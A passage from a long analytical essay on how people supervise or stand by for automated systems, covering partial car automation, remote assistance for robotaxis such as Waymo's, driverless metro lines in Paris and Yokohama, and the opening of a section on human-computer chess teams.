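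In the crash that killed Herzberg, shared control would probably have kept the operator's eyes on the road, because she would have been steering by hand. But the wheel could not have warned her of the obstacle. For most of the 5.6 seconds, the software was not responding to it, so the motor would have put no force on the wheel. Norman's first officer would have helped more by saying that there was something ahead and he couldn't make out what it was. The software had enough information to give that warning several seconds before the crash, but Uber had given it no way to do so.

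Uber later told the investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, this is the process de Winter relies on, in which engineers study an accident and remove its cause. The board also asked the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to require companies that test automated cars to submit assessments of their own safety. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March.

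### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Supporters of automation usually cite road deaths first. After the Tempe investigation, the NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people had died in US highway crashes in 2018, and that human error was directly linked to the large majority of those crashes. Critics can point to crashes involving automated driving technology. De Winter and colleagues mention that carmakers reported almost 400 of these in the US between July 2021 and May 2022.

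Neither figure shows whether partial automation makes a car safer. The first doesn't show how many of those people a Level 2 system would have saved, or how many others it would have endangered. Interpreting the second requires knowing the distance driven with the automation on and how often manual drivers crashed on the same roads. Drivers tend to use these systems on motorways, which are safer per kilometre than other roads. The cars are also likely to have automatic emergency braking, which might contribute more to a good safety record than the automated steering does. A fair test would compare otherwise identical cars, with and without Level 2 steering, on similar trips.

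The evidence about how people behave with these systems is better. Abbink cites a study of people using them on real roads, which found that drivers felt comfortable doing other things at the wheel. They also reported needless braking and failures without any warning. In 2026 George and colleagues still described it as a paradox that drivers must stay constantly attentive although they have much less to do.

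Carmakers try to deal with this by monitoring the driver. The simplest systems check for hands on the wheel and sound an alert if they find none. In one of the first fatal crashes of a partly automated car, the driver had ignored several such alerts before hitting the side of a truck. Volvo's Pilot Assist uses lights and warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel, and a study found that driving with it was more work than driving by hand. Holding the wheel is also weak evidence that a driver is paying attention. The inattentive driver in the worked example was still holding it, with 17 per cent of the authority.

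Some cars have cameras that check whether the driver is looking at the road and give a warning if not. This measures attention more directly, though a driver can look straight ahead and think about something else. The warning also has to be immediate. A camera in the Tempe car recorded the operator looking away, but the recording was useful only to investigators after Herzberg had been killed.

The driver may stop watching only at Level 3 and above. Mercedes-Benz announced a Level 3 system in 2021 and said that drivers could work or read the news while it was on. It operated on particular stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h and gave the driver ten seconds to take over. Slow motorway driving is about as simple as driving gets, and it is where Petermeijer's curves would place the first car that lets its driver stop watching. Ten seconds is more than most people need to grab the wheel, but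 much less than the 40 seconds that some may need to steer steadily. At higher speeds, the system would have to detect hazards much further ahead to give the same notice. Some specialists doubt that anyone should rely on a driver who has stopped watching, and want manufacturers to skip Level 3.

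## Robotaxis that ask people for help

Around 2012, Google lent some employees cars that drove themselves on motorways and told them to keep watching the road. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, said in 2017 that film from inside the cars showed people using their phones, putting on make-up and napping. Google dropped the design years before the first Level 3 car went on sale, and set out to build a car whose passengers would never have to drive. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016.

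Removing the driver is the main alternative to designs in which a person and a car share or trade control. The car then doesn't depend on a driver who may be inattentive or have to take over suddenly. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, operate at Level 4. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and now operates in 15 markets. Nobody sits behind the wheel on these rides, but people in distant offices still help the cars.

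### How a car gets help

Companies call this work remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, distinguishes it from remote driving. A remote assistant gives information or advice, and the software on board decides whether and how to act on it, while a remote driver would steer and brake. Interiano works for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, and was replying to Edward Markey, a US senator who asked seven companies in February 2026 how far their vehicles depend on people.

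Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, gave Markey the most detailed account. A request for help goes roughly like this:

1. The software comes across something ambiguous. It may send a request even if it could safely go on without an answer.
2. The request goes to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question. Until then, no agent has been watching the car.
3. The agent looks at the scene and replies with a fact or a suggested path. The work ranges from checking whether a car is clean to finding a way round an obstacle.
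4. Meanwhile, the software keeps control of the car, and it usually settles the question before the agent replies.
5. If a reply does arrive, the software compares it with what the sensors now show, and can use it, delay it or reject it.
6. The agent goes back to the pool and waits for the next request, probably from a different car.

In one of Waymo's films, the software waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, then merges back into the road after the agent proposes it.

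The whole exchange takes seconds. A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds one way from Waymo's American centres and 250 from those in the Philippines, so most of the wait is for the agent to look and answer. An exchange this slow can't prevent a collision, so the software brakes and swerves without human input. If the connection fails, the car should still be able to find a place to pull over.

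Waymo's Event Response Team handles collisions and other emergencies. Its members are the company's most experienced agents, and all of them work in the US. They talk to passengers and police, gather data for regulators and arrange towing. The NTSB found that after a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The agent had no part in the braking. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that the student had crossed quickly between two vehicles and had minor injuries.

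The team also has a tool for a car that has stopped on a fast road in the lane beside the shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used the tool except in training.

These agents are on call, which is a much better job than Uber gave its operator in Tempe. They don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, and a tired agent can log out and leave the next request to somebody else. But a remote agent starts with no situation awareness, while a supervisor who has been watching knows what led up to the problem. Waymo's agents also have only seconds to prepare, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators could come in early, and Waymo measures its agents' performance by handling time as well as correctness.

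### What the other companies allow

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their remote staff don't drive the vehicles, but Tesla's staff sometimes can. The delays below are for a one-way signal, and some of the figures come from the companies' later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Delay (milliseconds) | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise driverless lorries | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
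| May Mobility | Suggest or approve moves outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; the response team can make a stopped car creep | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
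| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | At worst 333 | United States |

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Its remote staff can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its system. If nothing else works, they can take control of a stationary car and drive it. Tesla says this moves a badly placed car sooner than waiting for somebody to reach it. For those few metres the remote worker is driving, an arrangement called traded control, so delays matter much more. Markey's staff cite research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time, which is tolerable on an empty street but not beside a pedestrian.

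Waymo's creeping tool differs only slightly from Tesla's nudge, although Waymo insists that its tool is not remote driving. In both cases, a remote person decides that a stopped car should move, and the car moves a short distance.

The companies also disagree about how long people can do this work well. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's staff rest for ten minutes after every 75 minutes of work.

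Engineers can remove causes of requests for help one at a time. At Motional, the share of remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent now, because the software has become better at changing lanes and going around them. Motional gave only shares, not totals, so this doesn't show how much less help its cars get overall.

### Forty-three cars for each agent

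Waymo kept its staffing confidential until February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) then reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and 3,000 vehicles, which drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 posts filled for all 168 hours of a week takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours each.

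The arithmetic is simple:

- 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent
- 70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week
- 4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour
- 400,000 rides ÷ 11,760 ≈ 34 rides per agent-hour

Waymo's vehicles drive a total of 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty, whether busy or idle, so the figure doesn't show how far a vehicle goes between requests. If a request takes 30 seconds, an agent who never paused would handle 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles of driving. An agent who was busy 5 per cent of the time would handle six, or one for every 57 miles. Waymo's figures are compatible with both. They also average busy evenings with quiet nights, and the 43 vehicles may include some that are parked or charging.

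Even an accurate count of requests would be hard to interpret, because it would combine requests about cleanliness with requests about blocked roads and include the questions the software settled by itself. It would be more useful to know how often a person's answer changes what the car does, and how many trips would have failed without that answer. Markey asked for the first figure, but no company gave it. McNamara wrote that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well the software performs. That is hard to reconcile with McNamara's other claim, that disclosing such data would give competitors deep insight into Waymo's engineering.

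McNamara said that requests per mile have fallen materially and that Waymo expects them to keep falling. The fleet has also grown. In *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, Herger (2026), who writes as an enthusiast, puts it at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. Waymo does not seem to have published a newer count of agents. If it still had 70 on duty, there would now be 57 to 64 vehicles per agent. Waymo would need 93 to 105 agents to keep the February ratio.

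### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped where they were with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of a junction, so other drivers had to swerve round them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark lights that day, but occasionally ask an agent to confirm what they should do. Briefly's *Waymo updates fleet in response to Bay Area outage chaos* reports that these requests surged and created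 a backlog.

A made-up example shows how fast such a backlog can build. Suppose 800 cars send a request at the same moment and each takes an agent 30 seconds. If all 70 agents drop everything else, they need

800 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 343 seconds,

or nearly six minutes, to answer them all. The average car waits about three minutes at its dark junction, drives on to the next one, and may have to ask again. A real queue could move more slowly, because some agents would be busy and others might not be certified for that question.

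On an ordinary day, 70 agents may be plenty. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an agent 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About 30 cars will need one at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. Seventy simultaneous requests would be more than seven standard deviations above the average, which practically never happens. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at once, and the average then no longer indicates how many agents are needed. Conventional taxis don't have this problem because each has its own driver.

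The outage also weakens the argument that a car, unlike an aircraft, can simply stop. The argument holds for one car, but many cars stopped at junctions across a city can hold up fire engines and ambulances, even if every passenger is safe.

Waymo paused its service in the affected area during the outage. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company directed cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in phases to avoid adding to the congestion. Afterwards it began updating the software to give cars information about regional power cuts and help them cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. According to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters report, Waymo had set up its confirmation checks in the early days of the service and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Philip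 Koopman, an engineer who often criticises the industry, said, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." He and Missy Cummings, another engineer and frequent critic, wanted operators to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

To fix the problem, Waymo said its cars would ask for help less often, which reduces the human role and also removes a check. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available. This would keep the queue for help short when demand builds slowly, but it would not help much if the power went out when all the cars were already on the road.

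### A wrong answer about a school bus

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, presents five main findings. The companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Only Waymo uses remote staff abroad, and only Waymo has a substantial share of remote staff without a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's remote agents are in the Philippines, where they must hold a local licence. Delays varied widely between companies, and no federal standard defines what is acceptable. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Texas cast doubt on that.

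Politicians have focused on Waymo's use of remote assistance workers in the Philippines. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate the practice. But the Texas incident had nothing to do with the Philippines, and the car was stationary at the time.

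On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The NTSB found that the software then sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo waited, another car passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, followed by a car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

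Markey's staff asked whether the agent had held a US licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems likely, because the agent worked at an American centre and a delay of a fraction of a second shouldn't matter much for a bus loading children. The investigators have not yet published a cause. The car had already correctly stopped, and the human check made the result worse.

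The software's ability to reject advice did not help either. It can reject a suggested path if the sensors show a cyclist in the way, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer to a question of fact, because it asked only after failing to answer the question confidently itself. One safeguard would be to require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, as EU law requires two people to confirm a biometric identification. That would double the number of people needed for these requests, and both agents might make the same mistake.

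Waymo's trouble with school buses extends well beyond this agent. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counted at least two dozen violations in Austin, including four after a November 2025 software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo's chief safety officer replied that its cars were better around school buses than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year in the district. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so the comparison means little unless we know how many school buses each group encountered. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman judged that the December recall, which covered this software, had not fully fixed the problem.

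NHTSA is now examining the same question. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for fully deploying its fix. More cars and closer attention may explain some of that increase, but the fix didn't end the violations.

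### How safe the cars are

Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The company has since passed 200 million miles and now claims a 95 per cent reduction, according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but regulators hold the underlying crash reports, and the company does not ask to keep its descriptions of the crashes secret. A reduction that large would be hard to explain by favourable counting alone.

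Raw crash counts are easier to find but less informative. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. Waymo also put many more cars on the road over that period. More than 80 per cent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo was stationary in 82 of them. The article also describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos, in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three.

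Experts told the newspaper that the record is hard to judge because it comes from limited operating conditions. Death rates are even harder to compare. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only two or three in 200 million miles, too few to measure a difference with any confidence.

Tesla gives outsiders much less information. It did not answer Markey's question about past incidents, and its service operates in a narrower range of conditions. In October 2026 it moved its closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. Elon Musk said the service could not run later yet because the cars had to avoid pets that are hard to see in the dark.

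Crash statistics also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. None of the school bus violations that Waymo reported led to a collision, so they don't affect its crash rate. Neither does a car driving into roadworks and stopping in time. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars over the risk that they would drive into closed lanes at speed. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways for repeatedly entering active construction zones, and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides across the country.

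According to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), from the Bulgarian outlet Sega, three Waymos entered the same construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, while its city rides continue without a driver. Supporters of permanent shared control can fairly cite the freeway tests as a small but clear case of a company that removed people and had to bring them back.

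The freeway incidents also show a limit of on-call help. An agent can advise a car about a closed lane only if the software detects something odd and requests help. A supervisor in the driving seat who was still watching might have noticed the cones unprompted. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted operators on site for such events, a role Waymo's agents can fill only when called.

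Waymo's good record on injuries comes from the cars and their human agents working together, so it doesn't show how the software would do alone. Without the intervention rates, nobody outside the company can estimate the difference.

### Who answers for a car without a driver

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, not Uber. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to prevent that outcome for cars it recognises as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to drive itself without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car never qualifies because it needs a driver to do that monitoring. Remote assistance like Waymo's would probably be compatible with the Act, since the agents answer questions and don't watch the road.

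Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the car drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. Regulators can fine it or withdraw its authorisation, and hiding safety information from them can be a crime.

The law then separates cars by whether they need someone on board. Some will have a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is on, but who must take over when the system gives proper notice. That person also remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A robotaxi travels without a user-in-charge, so a licensed operator has to oversee it and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

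If an agent in Britain gave a wrong answer about a school bus, the companies would probably be responsible for what the car did next. A worker who drove the car remotely, as Tesla's staff may do, would be in a weaker legal position, because the car would no longer be driving itself. The Act thus meets Abbink's condition for trading control, that the company accept responsibility, without requiring a person in the control loop.

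### Mindell's prediction, eleven years on

In 2015 Mindell predicted that the fully driverless car would not be the most successful kind. If success means the number of cars sold, he is still right, because most driving automation on sale works at Level 2. But his reasons have not held up well. He thought driverless cars would need to be perfect, yet Waymo's cars give half a million rides a week even though they have had trouble with school buses and construction zones. One reason they can operate without being perfect is that a car can usually slow down, stop or request human help when it is uncertain.

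The public unease he expected has not kept passengers away either. Understanding Robots' *How Waymo plans to grow its fleet and stay ahead of Tesla* identifies the supply of vehicles, rather than a lack of passengers or agents, as the biggest obstacle to Waymo's growth.

The on-call staff support Mindell's broader view that automation changes the human role without eliminating it. A person is always available to help a Waymo, so the car is not fully autonomous in the sense used here. But Mindell predicted that a car with a person in control would outperform one without. An agent in Michigan who spends a few seconds on a car and then turns to another is not in control of it in any ordinary sense, so counting that agent as the driver would change the meaning of his prediction.

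The amount of human work has also fallen sharply. A taxi driver might complete two or three rides an hour, while Waymo completes 34 for each hour of an agent's time. This comparison overstates the reduction because it omits depot workers. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that each depot has about 70, who park, charge and clean the cars. But ordinary taxis also need fuel and cleaning, and the depot work takes place between rides. Unless the depots employ nearly as many people as it would take to drive the cars, robotaxis have eliminated most of the labour.

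If requests keep getting rarer, Waymo's agents will become like the person who answers a lift's emergency button, whom hardly anyone thinks of as operating the lift. They still had a much larger role in December 2025, when cars waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out for an agent to tell them to go.

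## Driverless metro trains

Driverless trains were carrying passengers long before Google lent self-driving cars to its employees. The Port Liner in Kobe, Japan, opened in 1981, and the first metro line in Lille, France, followed in 1983. By the end of 2023, metro lines with no staff on board their trains covered 2,279 kilometres in 60 cities, or 11 per cent of the length of the world's metros, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). If people have handed over any safety-critical job to machines, driving metro trains should be one.

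### Five grades of automation

Metro engineers describe how much a train does by itself with five grades of automation, usually written GoA0 to GoA4.

| Grade | What the system does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive by sight, like a tram driver in street traffic |
| 1 | Brakes if the train goes too fast or passes a stop signal | Drive and work the doors |
| 2 | Drives from one station to the next | Start the train, watch the track and take over if something fails |
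| 3 | Drives with nobody in the cab | Usually work the doors and help in an emergency |
| 4 | Does everything in normal service, including the doors | Nobody is on board |

"Driverless" can refer to grade 3 or grade 4 trains. London's Docklands Light Railway has no drivers but is grade 3 because a member of staff travels on each train, according to Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1*. UITP's 2,279 kilometres cover only grade 4, also known as unattended train operation. A grade 2 driver supervises much as the driver of a Level 2 car does, but has a task at every station, which leaves less time for the mind to wander.

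### How a train runs with nobody on board

An unattended train doesn't have to recognise the train ahead of it. Older signalling divides the track into blocks and admits one train to each. In newer systems, trains report their positions by radio, and the signalling calculates how far each may go before it gets too close to the next. For example, a train moving at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres a second, and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs

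16.7² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 139 metres

to stop. If the track is clear for that distance plus a margin, the train can keep its speed. Otherwise it brakes. The protection system that enforces this limit works separately from the system that drives, so if the driving system goes too fast, the protection system should stop the train.

Signalling of this kind can't detect a person on the track, so operators try to keep people off it. Many use platform doors, which open only when a train has stopped in the right place. Nuremberg has no such doors and relies on sensors that stop trains if somebody falls from the platform. Many unattended trains also have a bar in front of the wheels that applies the brakes when it hits an obstacle, and smoke detectors that alert the control centre.

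Platform doors create the risk that a passenger will get caught between them and the train. The manager of line 1 in Paris told ITS International that this risk was unacceptable on an automatic line, so his company had to invent a way to deal with it.

Every car on line 1 has cameras and an alarm, and controllers can speak to passengers at any time. When someone sets off the alarm, the pictures from that car appear in the control centre. A moving train continues to the next station before stopping, so that staff can reach it and passengers can get out.

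### Converting line 1 in Paris

Line 1 of the Paris metro opened in 1900 and is the network's busiest, with about 750,000 passengers a day. RATP, which runs the metro, had opened line 14 as an unattended line in 1998 and wanted to find out whether it could convert an old line. Its board approved the conversion of line 1 in April 2004, and the first unattended trains carried passengers in November 2011.

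The city's highways authority insisted that the work not interrupt train traffic, so engineers laid the new signalling over the old, which let one control centre run trains with and without drivers. They strengthened and raised the platforms at night, then closed each station while the concrete set. They installed three platform doors a night and spent 10 to 14 days on each station. Until the new trains arrived, drivers had to stop the old ones in line with the platform doors, and according to Rail Engineer they missed only about once in 10,000 stops.

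RATP said it had not interrupted the service, but CLEARSY's *Opening and closing Screen Doors Line 1 Paris* (2020) describes periods of up to several months when whole sections closed at certain times, such as Sunday mornings, and shuttle buses ran instead.

Line 1 had about 250 drivers, and the new system needed none of them. RATP began negotiating with the unions in 2007, four years before the first unattended train ran. Drivers could move to another line, stay until the conversion was complete and then retire, or retrain for a more senior job in the control centre or the stations. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a study by RATP Dev, a RATP subsidiary that runs metros for other cities, claims that automation "redefines rather than removes human roles". This fairly describes what RATP offered its drivers, although the job of driving trains on line 1 did disappear.

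Rail Engineer put the cost at €600 million, with €400 million for trains, €150 million for control and communications, and the rest for platform doors. A line 1 manager quoted in The Hindu's *A silent underground transformation in Paris* gave a total of about €700 million. The old trains replaced even older ones on line 4, so much of the €400 million went on trains the network could use anyway. Excluding the trains, the conversion cost €200 to €300 million. If each of the 250 drivers cost €60,000 a year, an assumed figure, doing without them would have saved €15 million a year. At that rate, the savings would have taken 13 to 20 years to cover the conversion, even if RATP had hired nobody in their place.

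Saving on wages was therefore a weak reason to convert line 1, and RATP chose the line because it was severely overcrowded. While old and new trains ran together, they could run every 105 seconds, or about 34 times an hour. RATP expected to reduce this to 85 seconds, or about 42 times an hour, once all the trains were new. Community of Metros adds that removing the driver's cab would make room for 6 per cent more passengers. An early test went well. On 9 January 2012, a breakdown on a suburban railway sent its passengers to line 1, which carried a million people that day. Many of the line's trains still had drivers, so automation doesn't fully explain this result.

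### When a train stops in a tunnel

On an ordinary trip, nobody does anything for a particular train. Controllers watch the whole line on screens, add trains when platforms fill up and can change how long trains wait at stations. Station staff look after passengers, and technicians maintain the trains and the track. People matter much more when a train stops between stations. Practice varies, but the response typically goes like this:

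1. The controllers see that the train has stopped and hold the trains behind it, at stations if they can.
2. They look at the pictures from the cars and speak to the passengers, partly to discourage them from forcing the doors and walking onto the track.
3. They try to clear the fault remotely, for example by restarting a piece of equipment.
4. If that fails, they send somebody to the train. RATP created roving teams for this on line 1 and placed one every four or five stations.
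5. The person who gets there fixes the fault or drives the train by hand to the next station. Line 1 has kept some signals for this purpose.
6. If the train can't move, another train may push it, or staff may cut the power and lead the passengers out on foot.

Staff on driverless lines drive trains only when something has failed, so they get little practice. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes this problem. Drivers who retrained for the control centre brought their experience with them, but their successors will have to learn from exercises. RATP Dev recommends repeated drills and simulated crises, because incidents on these lines can escalate quickly.

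The roving teams are on call. The controllers supervise the whole line, but for any single train they are closer to on call, since none of them watches it as closely as a driver did. Maintenance staff take no part in operation. A grade 4 line is not fully autonomous in the strict sense, because people are supervising or standing by throughout. These staff are less involved in a normal trip than Waymo's agents, who may have to answer a question before an undamaged car can continue.

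### Yokohama, 1 June 2019

The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, had run unattended since 1994. A train with 25 people on board was due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus at 8:15 p.m. on 1 June 2019, but it set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to a break in the wire that carried the command to run outbound, away from the terminus. A separate wire carried the inbound command. The outbound wire had been rubbing against a steel edge, probably since the manufacturer installed it.

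1. The wire broke during an outbound trip about an hour before the accident. The train carried on normally, because the motor controller stored the last direction it had received and used it when neither wire was live.
2. On the way back, the inbound wire worked, so the stored direction changed to inbound.
3. At the terminus, equipment beside the track ordered the train to switch to outbound. The train confirmed the change, but the confirmation came from a different circuit, which selects the driving desk.
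4. The order to depart followed. Both direction wires were dead, so the motors used the stored direction and drove the train towards the buffers.
5. The train had a function for detecting backward movement, but it worked only if one of the direction wires was live.
6. Eight seconds after it began to move, the train hit the buffers at 25 km/h. They could cope with a collision at up to 10 km/h.

A further safeguard should have braked any train that ran past its stopping point, but the active antenna was at the other end of the train and entered the protected section only after the impact.

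Two dispatchers were monitoring the trains and stations, while a third watched the power supply and other equipment. According to the company's statement in SoraNews24 (2019), none of them noticed the reversal before the crash. They found out from a brake indicator, a passenger on the intercom and the station staff. Eight seconds was too short for their supervision to help, but people were essential afterwards. Station staff boarded the train within about three minutes, and rescuers had brought out all the injured by 8:56 p.m.

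A driver would probably have prevented the crash. The train accelerated at about 0.87 metres per second squared, so after five seconds it had covered about 11 metres and was moving at roughly 4.3 metres per second. Braking at 1 metre per second squared from that point would have stopped it in about 9 more metres, short of the buffers, which were 24.5 metres from the starting point. Anybody in the cab would have felt the train going the wrong way well before the five seconds had passed. The investigators also said that crew can be expected to notice such a fault and stop, while an unattended system has to detect it by itself.

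However, a simple check would also have worked. Japan's six other operators of unattended lines all had systems that compared several direction signals and kept the train still if they disagreed. The Yokohama company and its suppliers had held 63 design meetings without studying what would happen if both direction wires went dead. The company thought the train's manufacturer was responsible for the whole design, while the manufacturer thought the makers of the individual devices were responsible for theirs. The motor controller had a good record on ordinary trains and the direction circuit had a good record on the line's older trains, but combining them was dangerous.

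According to slides from ALAMYS (2012), the Latin American metro association, RATP required the system on line 1 to be "better than the train driver in all fields", which meant analysing all the drivers' safety tasks. It would be easy to leave out noticing that a train is going backwards, because drivers do it without trying.

Drivers returned to the Yokohama line for the summer while the company made changes. The motors now run only if exactly one direction wire is live, and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves while neither wire is live. At the end of August, officials attended tests for the return to automatic running.

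### Why the track is easier than the street

A train can't leave its rails or guideway, so the software only has to decide when to go and how fast. Uber's car had to classify Elaine Herzberg and predict where she was heading. A metro operator avoids that problem by keeping nearly everything except its own trains off the track and stopping for anything else that gets onto it. The trains also pass the same places hundreds of times a day, and one control centre can stop all of them, whereas Waymo could stop its own cars but not the traffic around them when San Francisco's traffic lights failed.

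When a metro train stops in a hot tunnel, hundreds of people need help, whereas a taxi passenger can usually get out and walk away. Better driving software won't remove that need, although more reliable trains would make it rarer.

Metros support the view of Abbink and colleagues that full automation suits predictable surroundings, but somebody has to create and pay for that predictability. RATP had to rebuild the platforms of a line that had been running for a century. Their other condition is that failure must be tolerable, and a collision between two full trains would not be. Engineers meet this condition by designing trains to brake whenever an essential signal is missing. In Yokohama, a train's motors kept running even though such a signal was missing. The fault was inside the train, so predictable surroundings did not protect against it.

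The cost of preparing a line helps explain why most metro trains still have staff on board after four decades. UITP found that the unattended share of the world's network rose from 6 per cent in 2013 to 11 per cent in 2023. Unattended lines accounted for about 17 per cent of the net growth in metro length over those ten years, and nearly a third of the growth after 2020. RATP Dev calls driverless operation increasingly the baseline choice for new lines. Its share of new track is rising, but most new track is not yet driverless.

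Counts of the total length of driverless metro lines differ. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports a study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger that found only 1,686 kilometres in 2023, or 9 per cent of the world's metros. The network has grown since then, and Gulf News' *List* gives 176 kilometres for Riyadh's new driverless metro alone. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* records a prediction made when there were only 53 such lines. By UITP's own count, the total passed 2,200 kilometres two years earlier than forecast.

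Driverless metro lines still have control centres and people on call, as supporters of permanent shared control can point out, but those people don't share the driving, and on a normal day they don't need to. These lines are good evidence that a machine can take over a whole safety-critical job when its operator controls the surroundings, but weaker evidence that the operator can then do without any staff.

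## Chess, and when adding a person improves a machine's result

What a person adds to a machine is easier to measure in chess than in a metro. A metro operator would have to send its controllers home and see what went wrong, whereas a chess player risks only a lost game. People, computers and teams of the two have all played under the same rules, with clear results. For some years the teams beat everybody else. In a May 2017 interview carried by Robohub, Mindell was still saying that the strongest chess players were "often the combinations of human and machine". If he was right, chess had complementarity, meaning that the team was stronger than the better of its two members.

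### Kasparov's experiment and two amateurs

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he tried playing with a computer instead of against one, in a format he named Advanced Chess. He describes the aim in *The Chess Master and the Computer* as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

Garry Kasparov's first opponent in computer-assisted chess was Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster, whom he played in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each had an hour per game and a computer running a chess program, or engine. A passage from Kasparov's essay on the blog Teeming Multitudes (2010) gives the result as 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers. He explained that he was normally better at calculating tactics, and the engines had removed that advantage. Neither player had to worry about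 blunders, so both could spend their time on planning. The match had only six games, and no computer played alone, so it couldn't show whether a grandmaster with an engine was better than the engine alone.

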